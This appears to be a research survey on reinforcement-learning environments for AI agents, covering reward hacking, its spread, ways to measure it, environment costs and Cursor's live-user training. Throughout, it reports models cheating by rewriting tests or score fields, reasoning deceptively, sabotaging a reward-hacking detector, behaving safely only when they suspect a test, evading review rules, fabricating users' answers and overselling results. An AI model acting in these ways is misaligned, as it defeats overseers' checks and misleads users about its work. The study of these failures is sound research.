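The best-known experiment on unwanted habits is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of ways to cheat on coding tasks, either by training it on synthetic documents that described the tricks or by describing them in the prompt. One trick was to end the test program early with the exit code that means success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning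 on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because such tricks worked there.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same time, it began to do other harmful things it had not been rewarded for. When asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in 50% of its responses, planning to give a friendly answer that hid a harmful aim. It also cooperated with malicious people in test scenarios. In another test, it worked as a coding agent in the experiment's own codebase to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

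MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. It behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. The safety training had rewarded good behaviour only in conversation, so the model could earn that reward without changing how it acted with tools and files. Good behaviour can therefore be as tied to its training environment as any other skill. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better.

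Because the researchers supplied the hacks, the experiment can't show how often a model would discover them on its own. They also chose vulnerable environments, which made cheating more likely. But they did not teach the model the sabotage or the deceptive reasoning, which are the surprising part of the result. The version with a prompt also makes it less likely that the synthetic documents caused the wider misbehaviour.

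OpenAI ran some of the same tests on checkpoints of its o3 model and found no misaligned behaviour. This doesn't contradict the Anthropic result, because o3 had rarely succeeded at reward hacking during that part of its training.

### Cheating that nobody taught on purpose

Knowledge of hacks can also get into training by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which a model must combine numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its answer file and the test file, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to accept any answer. Because the puzzle is arithmetic, a program can always determine which it did.

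With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then imitated a common first stage of training, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, though nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat. After training on these solutions, several models that had not learned to cheat in the first experiment did so during reinforcement learning, and one eventually cheated on 96% of puzzles, but Llama3.1-8B still did not learn to cheat.

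The habit then appeared on HumanEval, a benchmark of ordinary programming problems. Of one model's solutions that passed the visible tests, a monitor judged 4% to be cheating before any of this training and 41% after it. For another model, the share rose from 3% to 38%. These figures are approximate because the monitor was a language model that agreed with people only moderately to substantially.

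Models trained on o4-mini's solutions also changed how they cheated, from mostly rewriting the checking function on the puzzles to copying expected answers from the visible tests into their code on HumanEval. A model that had learned only to rewrite one function would not have done this, so Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a broader tendency to exploit whatever the grader checks. They did not test for sabotage or deception, so their result supports only part of what MacDiarmid and colleagues found.

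Removing the cheating examples before training kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. That was the best result of any remedy tested, but removing the examples requires a reliable way to identify them.

### Telling a model that it may cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues found another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Adding a single line to this effect to the prompt reduced the final rate of misaligned behaviour by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases.

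A likely explanation is that the same act means something different when it is allowed. In the text a model learns from before reinforcement learning, people who break rules to get ahead often do other bad things too. Rewarding forbidden cheating may therefore strengthen a whole pattern of bad conduct, whereas permitted cheating is more like bluffing at poker, which the rules allow. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that the added instruction ties the bad behaviour to an unusual prompt, so the behaviour is less likely to appear under ordinary ones.

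Khalifa and colleagues tried the method on their puzzles by telling the model to exploit the loophole during training, then removing the instruction for the test. The model almost stopped cheating in the test. But the share of puzzles it solved honestly fell early in training and only partly recovered. A model that earns its reward by cheating gets little practice at the real task, whether or not it was told to cheat.

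If the training instruction ties cheating to a particular kind of prompt, a similar prompt might bring the cheating back. *Conditional Misalignment*, a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues, warns that common remedies can hide misalignment until such prompts trigger it. A developer who uses inoculation prompting should therefore also test the model with prompts that resemble the training instruction.

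### Four environments with loopholes

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study that trained models in four environments with deliberate loopholes.

- In the first, formal and informal prompts called for different behaviour, and models learned to act safely when the writing style suggested a test and unsafely when it suggested an ordinary user.
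- In the second, models graded their own answers and faced occasional audits. When audits were rare, the models claimed to be correct regardless of the truth.
- The third rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference summary, and models produced high-scoring summaries that were less useful to read.
- The fourth asked for code inside a structured file that also had a field for the score. Models changed the score.

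IBM Research presents these as flaws in the environment that can mislead a model even when the reward is correct. That description fits the first case, where the writing style revealed which behaviour would be rewarded. It fits the third case poorly, because word overlap is a bad metric for summaries whatever the environment.

IBM Research's article reports that models that had learned one exploit could often use others or discover them faster. "Student" models trained on a cheating model's outputs also cheated more, much like Khalifa and colleagues' models after training on o4-mini's solutions. The article gives no rates, so it supports the claim that exploits spread but doesn't show how much.

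### Coding agents in real use

These experiments all take place in environments built for training or testing. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research group Transluce, instead analyses about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, uses detailed rubrics to look for overselling, where an agent claims more success than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, where it weakens a test or review process without permission.

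In one severe case of overselling, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a software design. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 blank answers. The agent made up a choice for each one, recorded them as the user's decisions, and saved them in a file that other agents would follow. The user wrote back, confused about where the answers had come from.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%, compared with 0.0% and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. The rates depend on who is using the agent and for what. One SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break. Without that user's cases, the rate would be about 1%. The judge counted a case as severe only if the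 transcript alone could prove it, so it will have missed some.

Agents often described skipping a check as "pragmatic", especially when they considered a change minor. A model rewarded for finished work might well act this way. But Transluce measured only how often the behaviour occurs, and a session log can't show whether the habit came from reinforcement learning, human examples or the instructions in that session.

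### Telling a general skill from a local strategy

A general skill relies on features that many environments share. Held-out tasks from the training environment can't distinguish it from a local strategy, which relies on a feature found only in that environment, because the held-out tasks have that feature too.

A policy trained in Corecraft might learn to ask for more results whenever a search returns exactly 10, and it would do well on every held-out task there. A developer could test whether the habit carries over by raising the search limit to 25 and changing nothing else. A policy that compares the number of results with the limit will ask for more when it gets 25, while one that only reacts to the number 10 will stop too early. The same kind of test would help with BabyAI. If Xi and colleagues' larger model depends on a list of valid actions, adding such a list to WebShop should restore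 most of its lost score.

An outside benchmark such as Toolathlon differs from the training environment in its tools, tasks and subject matter all at once. Success on it is good evidence of a general skill, but a failure alone doesn't show which difference caused it.

Cheating and honesty need a different test, one in which the grader rewards something the developers don't want. Otherwise, a model that does what its developers want will behave the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. OpenAI found in March 2026 that, during part of o3's training for capabilities, the model reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded or monitored. That makes such a test more important but also harder, because a model may recognise the test and adjust its behaviour.

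Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learns the reverse. Both then do the same task, and the difference in their behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader:

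gap = how often the first copy breaks a promise to finish the task − how often the second copy does

The documents have to describe both the grader and the developers. If they covered only the grader, a well-meaning model might assume that its developers wanted the same thing, and following one would look the same as following the other.

Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late checkpoint of o3 from a stretch of training that included no safety training. In the main task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and it can then complete the coding job only by breaking the promise.

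| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it learned from any documents as it did after learning from them that the grader rewarded completion. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise. The same checkpoint could therefore have looked trustworthy or untrustworthy, depending on what it had learned about the grader.

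Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints simply learn more from documents of any kind. They set other parties against each other on coding style, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. The gaps between these parties changed little during training, while gaps in the grader's favour grew. The growth was clear on some coding tasks and uncertain on others, and it was measured in a single training run.

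They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat by editing test files. This time, the invented documents were about a harmless style choice between two equivalent ways of building a list in Python. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before the model learned to cheat to 86 points afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents didn't mention test files, so gpt-oss-120b especially seems to have learned a general habit of pleasing the grader as well as one way of cheating.

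The method works better for finding this tendency than for ruling it out. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the results were reliable, and models sometimes failed to recall the documents during complex tasks. A small gap could therefore mean either that the model doesn't follow the grader or that the documents had little effect on it.

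## When does more realism repay its cost?

Money spent on making an environment more realistic can't also pay for more environments, better graders or more computing time, so a developer has to weigh the price of extra realism against the wasted training it would prevent. Interviews and news reports give a fair idea of the prices. The benefits are much harder to estimate because the experiments on transfer did not compare these ways of spending the same budget.

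### Prices in 2026

The people Barber and Denain interviewed gave prices for early 2026. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. A laboratory that wants to be the only buyer pays four to five times as much.

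Barber and Denain set these prices against an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, calculated it as follows:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts × 5 uses of the task = $2,400

The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for 2026. Rollouts in August 2025 averaged about 100,000 tokens, which lowers the $2,400 to $480. The $15 is what customers then paid for the output of xAI's model Grok 4, so the formula measures the sales a company gives up by training, not the cost of running the computers. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's margin on such sales at 85% or more, according to *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese account of their July 2026 podcast. At that margin, the rollouts priced at $2,400 would cost at most $360 to run. The $2,400 applies only to a company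 that could have sold all of that capacity.

Coding tasks have become more expensive since the interviews. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) report in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that leading laboratories will pay $5,000 or more for one decent coding task. Mechanize, which sells such tasks and published Erdil and colleagues' estimate, pays its engineers over $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each, or about $8,000 in salary per task. According to 许, the best coding tasks sell for more than $10,000, and the leading laboratories' combined budgets for environment data will far exceed $10 billion this year. Compute still costs more. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

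### A budget for 500 tasks

Suppose a developer wants 500 tasks set in one piece of office software.

| | Simple copy, cheap tasks | Exact copy, expensive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the software | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| 500 tasks | $100,000, at $200 each | $500,000, at $1,000 each |
| Cost of building | $120,000 | $800,000 |
| Training compute | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |

The cheap option saves $680,000. If wasted compute is the only concern, the expensive option is worth its extra cost only if it keeps more than about 57% of the compute (680,000/1,200,000) from being wasted.

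That threshold depends on the number of tasks, because the developer pays the extra $280,000 for the copy only once. For *N* tasks,

threshold = (280,000 + 800*N*) / (2,400*N*)

With 100 tasks the threshold is 150%, so the expensive option can't pay for itself this way. With 5,000 tasks it is 36%. It never falls below a third, because each expensive task costs $800 more, which is a third of the $2,400 of compute it uses. Kourabi and Patel note that laboratories reuse their website copies for later models, which spreads the cost further.

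At the newer price of $5,000 a task, the expensive option costs $2.68 million more to build, which is over twice the total compute cost. A lab that pays this much must either use far more compute per task than Erdil and colleagues estimated or expect a better model.

The value of a better model is the main thing the 57% figure leaves out. A useless task wastes compute and also leaves the developer with less training than planned. If all 500 expensive tasks are useful, and the developer keeps buying and training on cheap tasks until 500 of those are useful too, the cheap option costs more once about 34% of its tasks are useless. A company that earns billions from a model might also be willing to pay $680,000 for a slight improvement.

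A developer can limit the waste, however, by noticing it early. If every rollout on a task fails, the developer can drop the task after one use and lose $480 instead of $2,400. Even if all 500 cheap tasks were like that, the loss would be $240,000, much less than the saving. Faults that look like ordinary learning cost more. When a grader passes some wrong answers, the rewards within a group still vary, so the developer has no obvious reason to drop the task, and the policy trains on it all five times. This training may also make the policy worse, as it did for the models that Egashira and colleagues rewarded for writing "python".

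### Generating environments automatically

Language models can build environments for much less than $200 a task. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) describes steps common to many systems that do this. For a task about repairing a web service, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. A model chooses the kind of task from source material, such as code repositories, tool documentation or a short description.
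2. It sets up a working web service in a container and then breaks it, perhaps by changing a file's permissions. The agent's instruction mentions only that the site returns an error.
3. A program builds and runs the container. If that fails, the model reads the error message, corrects its code and tries again.
4. The health check that the service passed before the fault becomes the grader.
5. A strong model attempts the task several times, and the system discards the task if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds.

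Breaking a working system is a good way to create a task because undoing the damage always solves it. A task that a model simply invents may have no solution.

Environment builders discard many of their candidate tasks. One system, Endless Terminals, has a leading model attempt each task 16 times and drops about half of the tasks at that stage because no attempt succeeds. At 100,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, this check costs $24 per candidate, or about $48 per task kept. Projects that mine real bug fixes discard an even larger share. Kourabi and Patel describe one, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, just under 5%.

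Erdil and colleagues predicted that laboratories would move away from generated tasks, which they considered less varied and a weaker training signal. They argue that data and compute complement each other, so spending too little on tasks wastes compute. This is plausible, and they were right that task prices would rise to several thousand dollars. But they offer no experiment comparing models trained on the two kinds of task, and Kourabi and Patel expect that laboratories use automated pipelines like SWE-rebench's. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub.

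A better reason for caution is that success on generated tasks may not carry over to other tasks. Endless Terminals produced large gains on its own tasks but small ones on a benchmark written by people, unless the model had first learned from recorded examples. Zhang also points out that few systems check closely whether their generated tasks resemble the benchmarks used to test them. A program can confirm that a generated environment runs, but Li and colleagues find that methods for measuring its fidelity and variety are still underdeveloped. A developer could therefore buy thousands of working environments without knowing whether they resemble real workplaces or differ much from one another.

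### More exact copies or more variety?

The table shows roughly what $300,000 buys, not counting training compute. Kan and colleagues put average pay for experts at the data company Mercor above $100 an hour. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's AI data companies, puts the price of recordings at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, converted here at 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Option | What $300,000 buys |
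|---|---|
| An exact copy | One complex product, such as Slack |
| More varied environments | 15 simple website copies |
| Generated environments | About 6,000 tasks, counting only the check that they are solvable |
| Better graders | Up to 3,000 hours of expert checking |
| Recordings of real work | About 700 to 2,100 |

The developer with $800,000 could therefore spread 500 tasks, at $1,000 each, over 15 simple copies instead of one exact copy. The best evidence for doing so is the experiment by Liu, Guan and colleagues, in which irrelevant text helped skills transfer and realism did not explain the differences between environments. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of simple website copies, so it evidently values breadth, but the purchases don't show that the training worked.

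Adding variety also helps only up to a point. In Agent-World, a system that Zhang describes, the average score across four domains roughly doubled as the number of training environments grew from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off. Adding about fifteen environments is probably worthwhile when there is only one to start with, but probably not when there are already 900.

The evidence for better grading is stronger than the evidence for variety or exactness, because experiments have changed the grader or its protections and measured the result. Thaman's precautions prevented most of the detected cheating, and restricting access to some files costs far less than rebuilding Slack. Some sellers now advertise grading as well as realism. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a start-up that pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations. The start-up,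 Plato, checks whether an agent followed the rules as well as whether it got the right result. Plato says this prevents agents from gaming the test, but the article gives no figures.

One argument for more realism is that variety can't fix every error. If none of the fifteen simple copies ever times out, a policy trained in all of them gets no practice with timeouts. Simple copies are also often broken. A researcher at a laboratory told Barber and Denain that "everyone" has a model throw together a buggy website, and that this has produced many useless environments.

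Kan and colleagues argue for realism in the tasks themselves. When experts have to invent a task that a leading model can't yet do, they tend to write something contrived. Their example is a task from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, that asks for a travel itinerary and supplies more than a thousand words of detailed instructions. In real life, the hard part would be finding those details in emails, messages and websites. A task based on a recording of someone's working day avoids this problem. A language model can also use thousands of recordings of similar work to help draft the grading rubric, which a person then reviews and weights.

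A model that can tell its training environment is fake could also learn to behave one way in training and another in real use. Federico Cassano, who works on Cursor's coding model, Composer, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that training environments must match a user's computer as closely as possible, partly because a model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake one. This is a practitioner's observation, not a measurement, but the late o3 checkpoint shows why it matters, since that checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending on what it had learned about the grader.

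These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because some realistic details take much less work to add than others. A programmer could add the silent limit on Corecraft's search results to a simple copy in minutes. Timeouts, expired logins and limits on the number of requests are also easy to imitate. Zhang lists several of these among the details that synthetic environments still mostly lack, and reports a recurring observation that simple tasks in complex environments often teach more than complex tasks in simple ones. A developer should probably add such details, and check the graders, before paying $300,000 for a copy that also reproduces the menus accurately. Exact copying makes more sense when the developer already owns the software. According to AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, Cursor was building cloud machines for its product at the same time as its training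 system, so it could work on both together.

A small training run on each option, scored on the same outside benchmark, would settle many of these choices better than general arguments. Huxiu reports that Chinese model companies have begun to do something similar. They calculate the return on purchased data, train with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data proves poor.

### Cursor's training on live users

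A company with enough customers can train a model on their real requests instead of simulated ones. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor does this with Composer. (AI Beat covered their account in *the agent learns to dodge* in March 2026.) Cursor still trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, which it says works very well. But it finds users much harder to simulate than computers, and live use supplies real users.

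Each training cycle for Cursor's Composer model takes about five hours. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, and the company turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, runs the new version on benchmarks to catch any serious decline, and releases it. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the version being trained. Older data would make learning harder and, Jackson and colleagues say, increase the risk of overoptimisation.

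In a talk summarized in ZenML's *reinforcement learning for code generation and agent based development tools*, Cursor's team discussed several possible signals, including whether users accept an edit, whether the code stays in the project, whether users switch to another model, and whether they stop using Cursor. The team was wary of thumbs-up ratings because they come only from users who bother to rate. An open-source imitation described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* uses a simpler signal for code completion. A suggestion passes if the user accepts it within ten seconds, so a good one fails if the user reads slowly.

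In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not report the number of users or the margin of error. The first two measures resemble the signals used for training, so they could miss the same faults, such as a security hole in code that a user keeps.

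The signal is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make progress. One likely reason is that a user makes each request only once and the first attempt changes the files, so the developer can't compare eight attempts from the same starting point, as GRPO does. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. The variance of the pass/fail result is then 0.25. Of this, 0.16 comes from request difficulty. The policy can learn only from the remaining 0.09, which comes from differences between attempts at the same request.

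### Reward hacking with real users

Composer learned to exploit its reward in live use too. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer began to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Presumably, penalties had made ordinary attempts at such tasks less likely, which made invalid calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

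The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a question instead of writing code. If an edit that the user keeps earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1, and a question earns 0, then asking earns more on average than editing whenever the chance of a good edit is below half, even if the request was clear. Sometimes a question is the right response, but Cursor's reward did nothing to discourage further questions. Composer made fewer and fewer edits until the team noticed the trend and changed the reward.

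The users and the software were real in both cases, so a more realistic environment could not have prevented either failure. Both came from how Cursor turned users' behaviour into a score.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users complain when their code doesn't work, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. That is correct, but such a reward is hard to design. Cursor caught the drop in edits by monitoring Composer's behaviour, and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had pleased the users who tried it before release. Real users are good at noticing code that doesn't run, but much worse at noticing when a model agrees with them too readily.

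Feedback will also become slower as agents take on longer jobs. Users now typically respond within an hour of an edit, but they may start checking on agents only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, since the user will be judging a finished piece of work. Some faults, such as code that is hard to maintain, may take months to appear, far too late for a five-hour cycle.

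Training on real work also raises privacy problems, because code and office records can contain other people's secrets. Kan and colleagues report that Meta has begun to record its employees' screens, keyboards and mouse movements for training data, and that after employees objected, it strengthened the privacy protections and let them pause the recording for 30 minutes. According to Huxiu, Mercor has faced a class action after a leak of four terabytes of data, and Meta suspended work with Mercor.

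For some jobs, the main obstacle to training on real work is that mistakes are permanent. A programmer can usually reject a bad edit, but a customer can't always recover a mistaken payment, and an agent learning by trial and error has to make mistakes. Plato's simulated finance and healthcare offices let agents make mistakes without touching real money or records. A developer in these fields could train mostly in simulation and add a little supervised real work at the end. DreamGym's developers used a similar sequence, but their real environment was a benchmark shop where a wrong purchase cost nothing.
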